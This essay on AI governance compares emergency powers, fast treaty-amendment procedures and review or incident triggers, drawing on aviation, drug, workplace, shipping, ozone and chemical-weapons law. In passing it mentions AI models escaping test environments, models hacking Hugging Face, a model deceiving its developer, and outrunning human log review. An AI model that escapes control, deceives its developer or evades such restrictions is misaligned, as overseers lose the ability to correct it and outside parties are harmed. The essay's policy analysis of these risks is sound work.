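The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has had strong emergency powers for decades. It can issue an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, and in urgent cases it can send the directive straight to operators without consultation. A separate provision lets it issue any order needed to meet a safety emergency, including an order to ground aircraft. Neither kind of order has to expire by a set date. An airline or manufacturer can ask a federal appeals court to review either kind.

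On October 29, 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had falsely indicated that the nose was too high, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

The FAA issued an emergency directive on November 7, nine days after the crash. The directive gave airlines three days to add flight manual instructions for recognising the problem and cutting power to the motor that was pushing the nose down. It did not name MCAS, require software changes or ground the aircraft.

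In December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet would suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, or roughly one every two or three years, if Boeing didn't fix the software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On March 10, 2019, MCAS activated wrongly on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, and the plane crashed, killing 157 people. The pilots had cut power to the motor, as the directive instructed, but they couldn't move the controls by hand at that speed. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

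China grounded the aircraft the next day and the EU the day after. The FAA at first said it saw no basis for a grounding. It issued one on March 13, after satellite data and evidence from the crash site pointed to similarities between the two accidents. It lifted the grounding in November 2020.

The FAA had the legal power to ground the aircraft in November 2018, so a stronger statute would not have helped. Its first measure, a directive issued that month, was weak because it relied on pilots to diagnose a fault within seconds while several alarms were going off. The FAA had also accepted Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react. Grounding hundreds of aircraft after one crash, with the investigation barely begun, would have been hard to defend. By December the FAA had a much better reason to ground them, but the directive did not require it to reconsider when new evidence arrived.

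An AI regulator could easily repeat the mistake of the November directive. After an agent escapes from a test, the quickest order might tell the developer to warn its staff and watch the model more closely. If the model acts faster than a person can read its logs, the staff may not be able to stop it in time.

### Temporary drug scheduling

American drug law has a procedure between an emergency stop and an ordinary rule. To control a new drug permanently, the government normally has to weigh eight factors and obtain a scientific and medical evaluation, which can take years. Since 1984, the Attorney General has been able to place a substance temporarily in Schedule I, the strictest category, when necessary "to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which exercises this power, needs to consider only three of the eight factors, all concerning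 abuse of the drug and the risk to public health.

The DEA must give 30 days' notice before issuing a temporary order, so it cannot use one to stop something overnight. But the order then binds everyone, not just one manufacturer. It lasts two years, with a possible third if the DEA has started the permanent procedure. The statute bars direct court review of the order, but the Supreme Court held in *Touby v. United States* (1991) that a defendant can challenge it when prosecuted under it.

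Giving notice was valuable in the case of kratom, a plant that some people use to manage pain or opioid withdrawal. The DEA announced in August 2016 that it would temporarily ban the plant's main active ingredients. After protests from users and members of Congress, it withdrew the plan in October.

Expiry dates have a weaker record. In February 2018 the DEA temporarily banned a whole class of drugs related to fentanyl, because chemists kept altering the molecule slightly to get around bans on particular versions. The order could last at most three years. Congress extended the ban several times and made it permanent in July 2025, more than seven years after it began. Congress did at least have to vote for each extension.

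None of the American AI proposals clearly offers an equivalent. A FRONTIER Act order would apply to one developer's model, so if five companies released models with the same dangerous ability, the secretary would need a finding for each. A temporary rule for every model with that ability would be simpler, but a mistake in it would affect every developer.

### Emergency standards at work

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 provides for a kind of temporary rule that AI law lacks. The Secretary of Labor must issue an emergency temporary standard if workers face "grave danger" from a toxic substance or a new hazard and the standard is necessary to protect them. The standard takes effect on publication, without consultation. It also serves as the proposal for a permanent standard, which is due within six months.

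Courts have made this power hard to use. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used it to issue nine standards before the COVID-19 pandemic. Opponents challenged six of them in court, and only one of those six survived in full. After an appeals court blocked a 1983 standard on asbestos, OSHA did not use the power again until June 2021.

In November 2021, OSHA ordered employers with at least 100 workers to make sure staff either were vaccinated or wore masks and took weekly tests. The standard covered about 84 million people. On January 13, 2022, the Supreme Court blocked it by six votes to three in *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA*. The majority held that Congress had authorised OSHA to set workplace safety standards, not broad public health measures, and that a power of such economic and political significance needed clear words in the statute. It noted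 that people could catch COVID-19 at home, at school and at sporting events as well as at work, but accepted that OSHA could regulate special workplace dangers, such as those facing researchers who handle the virus.

The dissenters replied that the statute covers new hazards and grave dangers, and that nothing in it excludes a hazard because people also face it outside work. Their reading fits the statute's words at least as well as the majority's. But an agency planning to stop an AI model under an old statute should expect courts to take the majority's approach, even if the statute mentions emergencies. On the same day, the Court allowed the narrower vaccination rule for health facilities, which rested on a statute about the health and safety of patients.

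### The case against broad powers

Officials will sometimes misjudge an emergency. Early evidence about a model may come from a single test, and a flaw that looks unique may exist in every competing product, so halting one model would achieve little. The DEA, for example, called kratom an imminent hazard, then withdrew its plan to ban it within two months.

A government could also abuse the power. It might call a model dangerous because its developer had criticised a minister or refused a contract. If the evidence were secret, outsiders would struggle to tell a real emergency from a pretext, and the threat of a shutdown alone might make a company give in.

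Halting the model can also harm the people who rely on it. A clinic may use it to summarise patient records, and a security team may use it to find flaws before attackers do. A halt could leave the security team worse off while attackers switch to another model. In June, Anthropic's American customers lost access because of an order that was not aimed at them.

The FRONTIER Act addresses some of these concerns. Letting the company fix a problem first protects users as well as the company, and requiring officials to justify an order at a hearing makes a pretext harder to maintain. Legislators could also require officials to choose the narrowest restriction that would work, and developers to plan for essential users before an emergency. Automatic expiry helps only if renewal takes real effort. American national emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them, but presidents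 have kept renewing the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than 45 years.

Even without an emergency power, officials who think a model is about to cause a disaster will look for any law that might stop it, as the Commerce Department did in June. That law may not require a hearing or set an expiry date. This is a good argument for a narrow emergency power with its own procedure, but not for the open-ended wording in some current proposals.

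The safeguards also have a drawback, because they push officials towards mild first orders like the FAA's on the 737 MAX. One remedy is to write the next step into the first order. For example, an order that lets a model keep running without internet access could require the developer to shut it down if the model gets around the restriction even once, or if an outside evaluator has not confirmed within ten days that the restriction works.

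## How can a treaty be updated without being renegotiated?

Governments can agree in advance that some parts of a treaty, usually technical annexes, can be amended faster than the rest. They have done this for ship safety, the ozone layer, chemical weapons and aviation. No treaty yet limits the training of frontier models, but people drafting one have borrowed from these procedures.

### Why ordinary amendment is slow

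By default, a treaty amendment binds only the states that accept it. After a conference adopts the new text, each government seeks approval at home, which in the United States normally requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The amendment takes effect once enough states have ratified it, and the others remain bound by the old text.

Treaty amendments often fail to take effect because too few states ratify them. In October 1971 governments adopted limits on the size of tanks in oil tankers, so that a damaged ship would spill less oil. A shipping law database still lists the *1971 (Tanks) Amendments to the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution* (1971) as "Not yet in force". In 2016 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, voted to enlarge its governing Council from 36 members to 40. Nine years later its member states still elected only 36 because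 too few had ratified the change.

The faster procedures differ mainly in who adopts a change and whether a state can escape it.

| Procedure | Who adopts a change | How a state can escape it | Time from adoption to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit acceptance (ship safety) | Two-thirds of the governments voting in a committee | Object before the deadline | At least 18 months |
| Adjustment (ozone layer) | All parties by consensus, or two-thirds as a last resort | Leave the treaty | About eight months in 1990 and 1995 |
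| Schedule change (chemical weapons) | A council recommends it, and one objection sends it to all parties | Leave the treaty | About six months |
| Standard (aviation) | Two-thirds of a 36-member council | Notify a difference | Weeks to years |

### Ships: silence counts as consent

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, or SOLAS, sets rules for ships, including their lifeboats and fire doors. Governments amended the 1960 version six times between 1966 and 1973. Each amendment needed acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and none took effect. When governments rewrote the convention in 1974, they adopted tacit acceptance for technical rules, which means an amendment binds every party that does not object by a deadline.

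A proposal circulates for at least six months. A committee in which every party can vote then adopts it by a two-thirds majority of those voting. The deadline for objections is two years, or as little as one if two-thirds agree. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage, a measure of ships' size. Otherwise it takes effect six months after the deadline. A party that objected does not have to follow it, and any other party can delay applying it by up to a year.

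A treaty paper from the UK government (2020) describes a routine example of such an update. In May 2014, the committee amended the code for life-saving appliances and gave governments until July 1, 2015 to object. Too few objected to block the changes, so they took effect on January 1, 2016.

Governments have also used tacit acceptance after disasters. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left a Belgian port with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The committee adopted rules on indicator lights and cameras for such doors in April 1988, and they took effect in October 1989, 31 months after the accident. The security code for ships and ports, a much larger package, took effect nearly 34 months after the September 11 attacks that prompted it. Tacit acceptance removes the wait for ratifications, but governments still have to agree on a text, and the fixed periods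 add at least a year and a half.

The quick route covers only technical rules. A change to the convention's articles or first chapter binds only the governments that accept it, according to South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* (1951), which now reproduces the convention. The committee can therefore use the quick route to change lifejacket requirements, but not to loosen its own voting rules.

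### Ozone: adjustments that bind everyone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties can use an "adjustment" to tighten the timetable for a chemical already on its lists, but they need an ordinary amendment to add a new chemical.

The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, in its current form, requires adjustments to be based on scientific assessments and proposed to the parties six months before the meeting that decides on them. The parties must make every effort to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. A treaty database entry on *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes the unusual provision that these decisions "shall be binding on all Parties". A state that loses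 the vote can't opt out of the adjustment except by leaving the protocol, which requires a year's notice.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol used both adjustment and amendment in London on June 29, 1990. The *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) took effect for every party on March 7, 1991. The amendment adopted the same day, which added chemicals such as carbon tetrachloride, needed 20 ratifications. It took effect in August 1992, but only for the states that had ratified it. The United States took six years to ratify the 2016 amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants.

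Adjustments substantially changed the treaty. In 1987, industrialised countries agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons, the main ozone-depleting chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. In London they agreed to stop by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. The parties have kept using the procedure. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), a formal notice, records changes they adopted on December 7, 1995, which took effect on August 5, 1996.

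The Montreal Protocol's adjustment procedure is the best precedent for lowering a compute limit by collective decision. But although the procedure allows a vote, the parties have in practice adopted adjustments by consensus, so there is little evidence of how a major power would react to losing one. Substitutes for the controlled chemicals were also becoming available, which made each tighter deadline easier to accept.

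### Chemical weapons: one objection slows a change

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, including chemicals that aren't on its three lists. These lists, called schedules, determine which chemicals states must declare and open to inspection. A single "no" vote defeats an ordinary amendment to the convention, but states can change the schedules through an easier procedure.

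Any party can propose a change. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) evaluates it within 60 days, and the organisation's Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving it. All the parties then have 90 days to object. If the Council recommends approval and nobody objects, the change is approved. If any party objects, the decision passes to the yearly conference of all parties, which can adopt the change by a two-thirds vote if it can't reach consensus. An approved change binds every party after 180 days.

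The parties changed the schedules for the first time after someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, on March 4, 2018. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, traces the process through OPCW documents. In April several governments called for a change, apparently without realising that a state had to propose it formally. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands did so on October 16. The Council recommended their proposal on January 14, 2019, but in February it rejected a rival list from Russia. On April 9 Russia objected to the Western proposal, and Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's.

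Both proposals therefore went to the conference, which adopted them together by consensus on November 27, 2019, after Russia had modified its own. Russia agreed once other states accepted its additions, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The changes took effect on June 7, 2020, 27 months after the attack (OPCW 2019). Without the objections, the Western proposal would have taken effect in about October 2019. So Russia could not block the change, but it could delay it by about eight months and get its own additions accepted in return.

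Two months after the new schedules took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another nerve agent. Kelle notes that its structure combined features of several newly listed chemicals, but it was not on any of the lists. The general ban still covered it, as it had covered the Salisbury poison. An AI treaty that banned only listed research methods would not cover a new variant that a developer invented.

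### Aviation: comply or give notice

ICAO publishes standards for aircraft, airports, pilots and air traffic control as annexes to the 1944 Chicago Convention. Its Council adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote. Member states then have at least three months to register disapproval, and the standard fails only if a majority disapprove. A state that finds a standard impracticable can keep its own rule if it notifies ICAO of the difference. When the Council amends a standard, a state has 60 days to give that notice. Over the high seas, states must follow ICAO's rules of the air without exceptions.

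If a state opts out and its aircraft and crew certificates fall below the minimum standards, other countries need not recognise them, so its airlines may lose their foreign routes. The system depends on states reporting their departures from the standards honestly, and ICAO's auditors have found that some states don't report them.

How quickly an update takes effect depends on how much airlines must do to comply. In February 2016 the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft because they can catch fire. Airlines only had to stop loading them, and the ban took effect on April 1, less than six weeks later. Tracking aircraft over oceans took much longer because it required equipment and contracts. Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared in March 2014, and the Council adopted a standard for reporting an aircraft's position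 every 15 minutes in November 2015. The standard applied from November 2018.

### Chernobyl: a new treaty in five months

Governments can sometimes write a new treaty faster than they could amend an old one. Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on April 26, 1986. The Soviet Union acknowledged the accident only on April 28, after a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Government experts met in Vienna from July 21 to August 15 and drafted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. States adopted it on September 26, five months after the explosion, and it took effect on October 27.

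The convention was drafted and took effect quickly, partly because it required so little. If an accident releases radioactive material that could affect safety in another country, the state where it happened must notify the countries at risk and supply data such as the time, place and likely cause. That state judges for itself whether a release is serious enough to report. The convention sets no rules for building or running reactors and does not cover near misses, and reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. The drafters could also start from guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published in 1985, and the convention needed only three states' consent to take effect.

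States took far longer to agree on how to run reactors safely. They adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, eight years after Chernobyl, and left enforcement largely to peer review. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed an amendment to make operators upgrade existing plants. States could not agree on it at a 2015 conference and adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

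The AI equivalent of the 1986 convention would be a duty to warn other countries when a model escapes its developer's control and reaches computers abroad. Governments could probably agree on that within months of a serious accident, especially if they had a draft ready. A limit on training would be more like the reactor rules, because it would restrict what each country may build.

### Who would move the limits in an AI treaty?

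*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early attempt to draft a treaty for a moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, has since published a much more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10^22. It would also restrict research that makes powerful AI cheaper to train or violations harder to detect.

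An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body under a Director-General would run it. The text provides three speeds of change:

- In urgent cases, the Director-General could at once change the compute limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.
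- The technical body could make other technical changes, such as to its list of approved training methods, but either country could veto them.
- The Council could amend the articles themselves if its members all agreed.

Suppose inspectors discover a training method that achieves with 2 × 10^23 operations what used to take 10^24. The Director-General could lower the limit to 2 × 10^23 that day. If the United States agreed to keep the new limit and China refused, the limit would return to 10^24 after 30 days, so a developer could wait until then. The technical body could also pause a whole class of training runs, with no fixed end date, but either country could veto that too. It would help if an emergency limit stayed until both countries voted to lift it, because neither could then end it alone, though both would be more reluctant to grant the power in the first place.

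Ordinary parties would have much less say. They could recommend amendments, which the Council would not have to adopt, and attend a review conference every three years. An amendment would bind them as soon as the Council agreed. They could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable their large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues argue that a small Council makes the agreement more flexible because fewer parties could veto changes. They acknowledge that three years between conferences may be too long. By their figure, the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, or 27-fold between conferences, though the research restrictions are meant to slow that decline.

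Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" is at a much earlier stage. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree on human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) includes nothing on how governments would update the compact. It commits Britain's AI Security Institute to publishing details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami.

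G20 agreements are normally political promises, so leaders could revise the compact at any summit without ratification, but nobody could enforce it. If Britain wants binding rules later, it could keep the four aims in the main text and put the incident definitions and testing methods in an annex with its own amendment procedure. Adding that procedure after ratification would require an ordinary amendment.

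### Would states accept later decisions they oppose?

Governments have good reason to fear that a treaty will grow into something they never approved, and in the United States the worry is partly constitutional. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that yearly decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties on exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, were not law that American courts could enforce. It warned that treating them as law would raise serious constitutional problems. A body that rewrote AI limits every few months would invite a similar challenge, although the case did not concern adjustments, which have a firmer basis in the protocol's text.

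Two recent cases support this. In July 2025 the United States used an opt-out to reject amendments to the World Health Organization's rules on disease outbreaks. That October, governments were due to adopt a charge on ships' greenhouse gas emissions under a pollution treaty that, like SOLAS, uses tacit acceptance. The United States threatened supporters with tariffs and visa restrictions, and governments voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. The procedure, designed for technical details, gave little protection once a powerful state saw large economic stakes.

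Still, states do accept such terms. More than 160 have agreed to tacit acceptance in SOLAS, and every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol. They accepted because the later decisions were narrow, because they could opt out, or because they expected everyone to seek consensus first. An AI treaty could meet those conditions for incident report forms, test methods and security standards. If one country gave notice that it would use a different report format, the others would lose little.

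An opt-out from a training limit would do far more damage. A country that used it could pull ahead, giving its rivals a strong reason to leave too. A limit therefore needs to bind every country, as an ozone adjustment does, but neither the United States nor China is likely to let other countries impose one on it. The vetoes in the draft by Scher and colleagues are a realistic response. They also mean the limits could change permanently only if both countries agreed.

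### Few countries, fast change, poor measurements

AI's main advantage over shipping and aviation is that few countries are essential to an agreement. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain needs the United States and China on board for global guardrails. Two governments can settle a technical change in a meeting if they want to. A few other places also matter because they host the companies that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines. One is Taiwan, whose disputed status complicates any treaty.

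Speed is a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues use a rate at which the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, which is lower than the more recent sixfold estimate. Even at that rate, the computation needed roughly halves in the eight months that an ozone adjustment takes, falls about fivefold in the 18 months that SOLAS requires after adoption, and falls nearly 12-fold in the 27 months that the Novichok change took. Only the 30-day emergency power is clearly quick enough.

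Drafters could account for predictable advances by writing a falling limit into the treaty, as the Montreal Protocol did by scheduling its cuts years ahead. The limit might fall by two-thirds each year unless the parties agreed otherwise. The parties would then not need to vote to keep the limit up to date, but if the rate were badly estimated, the limit would become too strict or too loose, and the error would grow each year. They would still need the emergency power for sudden breakthroughs.

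Measurement is harder for AI than under any of the older treaties. Inspectors can count tonnes of a refrigerant, and a laboratory can identify a nerve agent from a sample, but nobody can tell from a finished model alone how much computation went into it. A new prompting method can also make an old model more capable without further training. The draft lets the technical body test models trained within the limits and use the results to revise those limits, but secret research would leave no such model to test.

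A change to the treaty would also have to reach the companies through national law. In 1990, the US Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency to speed up its own phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals whenever the Montreal Protocol's timetable became stricter. Current AI bills have no comparable link. For example, officials could not lower the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold by regulation, so if a treaty body lowered its limit, Congress would still have to vote to bring smaller models under the act.

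## What should start a review, and how often?

A review of a rule can begin on a fixed date, after an incident, when a model reaches a measured level of ability, or when experts raise an alarm. All four kinds of trigger already exist in law, but few of them require anyone to reconsider a rule.

| Trigger | Example | What it obliges someone to do |
|---|---|---|
| A date | The US Clean Air Act's five-year review of air quality standards | The Environmental Protection Agency must finish a review and revise the standards "as may be appropriate" |
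| An incident | Incident reports under California's SB 53 | The developer must tell the state, but nobody has to review the law |
| A measured capability | The thresholds in a developer's safety framework | The developer must apply the safeguards it promised |
| An expert warning | A "qualified alert" from the EU's scientific panel | Nothing, though the Commission may investigate the model |

### Dates and sunset clauses

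A date is the simplest trigger for a review because nobody has to notice or prove anything. SB 53's yearly advice on definitions and the reviews in Article 112 of the EU AI Act both work this way. Dates also make lateness easy to see. The State of California's official tracking page, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists a due date for the yearly summary of AI incidents every January 1 from 2027 to 2038, next to a column for the date the agency files it.

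Scheduled reviews often run late. Since 1980, the Clean Air Act has required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air quality standards every five years, but the agency missed the 1992 deadline for its standard on airborne particles. The American Lung Association sued, a federal judge ordered the agency to finish, and in 1997 it adopted the first limits on the finest particles. The next three reviews of that standard ended in 2006, 2012 and 2020, each more than five years after the one before. The deadline was still useful because it gave the association grounds to sue.

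A review can also arrive nearly on time and change little. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, required the Commission to report on it by May 25, 2020 and every four years after that. The Commission published the first report one month late and the second two months late, and proposed no amendments to the law with either. Leaving the law alone may have been right, but the duty to report gave the Commission no reason to act quickly if the law did need amending.

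A sunset clause is stricter, since the rule lapses on a set date unless the legislature renews it. When the US Congress passed the Patriot Act after the September 11 attacks, it set sixteen surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. One of the other two, which the government had used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, was due to expire again in June 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the programme. Congress had to act or lose the power, and it passed a law ending bulk collection. The sunset clause worked much better once the public knew how the government was using the power.

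A safety rule with a sunset clause can lapse by accident. American security standards for plants holding dangerous chemicals expired in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend them, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate. Opponents of a rule with a sunset clause can end it by delaying its renewal, even if they lack a majority. Sunset clauses are therefore better suited to emergency powers, where lapsing is the safer mistake, than to basic duties such as reporting incidents.

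Fixed review dates can be gamed too. A developer that knows when a review closes can delay releasing a controversial model until afterward. Officials can meet the deadline with a report that only recommends further study. A fixed schedule also doesn't respond to events between reviews, so the length of the interval matters.

### A simple model of the interval

The following model is an illustration, because nobody has measured its quantities for any AI rule. Suppose that each revision costs K, including officials' time, companies' costs of adapting and the loss of stability. A freshly revised rule does no harm by being out of date. The harm then grows steadily, so that a rule t years old does harm at a rate of h × t per year. Over an interval of T years, that adds up to hT²/2. Adding the cost of one revision and dividing by T gives

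average yearly cost = K/T + hT/2

A longer interval spreads the cost of revising over more years but leaves the rule out of date for longer. The total is lowest where its slope, −K/T² + h/2, is zero, which gives T = √(2K/h).

| Interval | Yearly cost if K = 2 and h = 1 | Yearly cost if K = 2 and h = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.25 | 5 |
| 1 year | 2.5 | 4 |
| 2 years | 2 | 5 |
| 4 years | 2.5 | 8.5 |

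With K = 2 and h = 1, the best interval is two years. If the rule ages four times as fast, the best interval halves to one year, because it shrinks with the square root of the rate of ageing. Even very fast technical change therefore does not justify constant revision if each revision is expensive. An interval twice or half the ideal length raises the yearly cost by only 25%, so legislators don't need precise estimates of K and h.

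The best interval is also shorter when revisions cost less. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends that public bodies review their arrangements for AI every three or six months, looking at incidents, near misses and model updates. With h = 1, a six-month interval is best if a revision costs 0.125, a sixteenth of the figure above. A cost that low is plausible for an agency's internal procedures but not for a statute.

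In the model, every review ends in a revision. But a review that only checks whether the rule still fits takes much less work, so legislators can schedule reviews more often than they expect to change the rule.

Its weakest assumption is that harm grows smoothly. Suppose a rule is revised every two years, and a new capability starts adding 6 units of harm per year. If the capability is equally likely to appear at any time, the next revision is on average a year away, so it does an average of 6 units of harm before the rule is revised, or 12 if it appears just after a revision. A shorter cycle would reduce this harm, but the government would then pay for extra revisions even in years when nothing happened.

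An event trigger handles jumps in capability more efficiently. If the new capability triggered a three-month revision, it would do 1.5 units of harm instead of 6. That prevents 4.5 units of harm, or a net 2.5 after subtracting 2 for the burden of an extra revision. If investigating a false alarm is as burdensome as 0.2 units of harm, the net benefit would outweigh the burden of twelve false alarms for every real one. A review trigger can therefore be fairly sensitive, as long as reviews take little effort and someone has time to do them.

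### What counts as an incident?

Laws set quite different deadlines for reporting incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares several, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives New York's deadline.

| Law | Deadline for a report |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days for other serious incidents |
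| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours |

A short reporting deadline matters most when officials might still limit the damage. For revising a rule, it makes little difference whether a report arrives in three days or fifteen. SB 53 lets a developer file an amended report when it learns more, which addresses the objection companies sometimes raise that they can't understand an incident that quickly.

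The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadline and is harder to write. Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, but four years later the definition of which incidents count was still unsettled, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote eight criteria for deciding when an incident deserves international attention and applied them to ten cases. Under these criteria, five cases warranted a coordinated international response, two warranted a lesser alert, and three warranted no response. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack.

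Harms that build up gradually are harder to use as triggers for a review. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, and each one alone might have looked too minor to report. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk refers to "a single incident" and doesn't provide for adding up related ones. EU financial regulation does better, because it requires firms to combine computer failures that share a cause. Gomez and colleagues would also monitor continuous harms, such as psychological damage from chatbots, against a baseline. Only an unusual rise would trigger a review, since officials learn nothing from a trigger that is always on.

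A rule's definitions also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a classification of incidents by type of technology, written before the current generation of language models, would now put most incidents under "other". Changing the categories often would fix that but make it harder to compare one year with the next.

Many countries are not yet arguing about definitions because they have no reporting duty of their own. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which leaves out the United States and China, found no such duty in ten of the twenty. Only three provisions in the sample set both a deadline and a penalty for missing it, and two of those came from the EU.

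### The case for near misses

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976, NASA began running a confidential system that collects reports of near misses in American aviation and circulates the lessons from them. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty.

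A near miss can reveal the same flaw as a disaster without the deaths, and near misses are usually far more common. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting them. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, assessed 24 countries in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

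SB 53 covers very few near misses. The main one is a model deceiving its developer, but according to the act's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour. The exemption is useful because developers might otherwise avoid running these tests, but it also means the state may not hear about some of the earliest warnings.

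After its models hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to widen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to treat as an incident "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Because of the word "could", the definition would include failed attempts. It would probably still exclude an agent's escape from its test environment if the agent threatened no outside company.

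Gomez and colleagues propose a list of events that always count, whether or not anyone is hurt: a model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of model weights, and a developer losing control of a model. They borrow the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report even a single case of smallpox. In each of these AI cases, the developer may see the danger but never learn about the harm because it happens elsewhere, so a law that required proof of harm would leave the developer with nothing to report.

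Companies have reasons to keep near misses quiet, including lawsuits and bad publicity. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests protecting firms from liability, or giving them credit for good faith, when they disclose near misses. This protection should not cover reckless conduct, or a company could escape responsibility for it by reporting it. American pilots who report a violation, for instance, lose their protection if it was deliberate or criminal.

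### Too many reports, or too few

A broad definition could bring officials more reports than they can handle. Automated monitors already produce so many alerts that staff at AI companies struggle to sort them. AI may help with the sorting. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) had models classify incidents by severity, cause and other features. After revisions to the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with human classifiers at least as well as they agreed with each other. The sample was small, and classifying a written report is easier than spotting an incident.

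Missed incidents are harder to deal with. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services running generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly may never have to report anything. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by a campaign group, objects that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

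California's Office of Emergency Services accepts reports from the public through the portal on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, so the victim of a hack can report it even if the developer doesn't. But the office only has to review developers' reports and can ignore the public's.

Even a perfect incident report would not start a review of SB 53. The office may pass the report to the legislature or the governor, and must send both a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but neither step obliges them to reconsider the law. Legislators could close this gap with little extra work by requiring the Department of Technology, which already advises them once a year, to do so again within 60 days of any serious incident.

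### If a model can do this, then...

A capability trigger depends on what a model can do, so it can apply before anyone has used the model to cause harm. The best-known examples are the "if-then" commitments in developers' safety frameworks. Under a typical commitment, if a model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure that ordinary users can't easily get that help from it. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, developers test for dangerous abilities and strengthen protections against theft and misuse as a model approaches the threshold. The policies METR compared also set conditions for halting development if the safeguards are not good enough.

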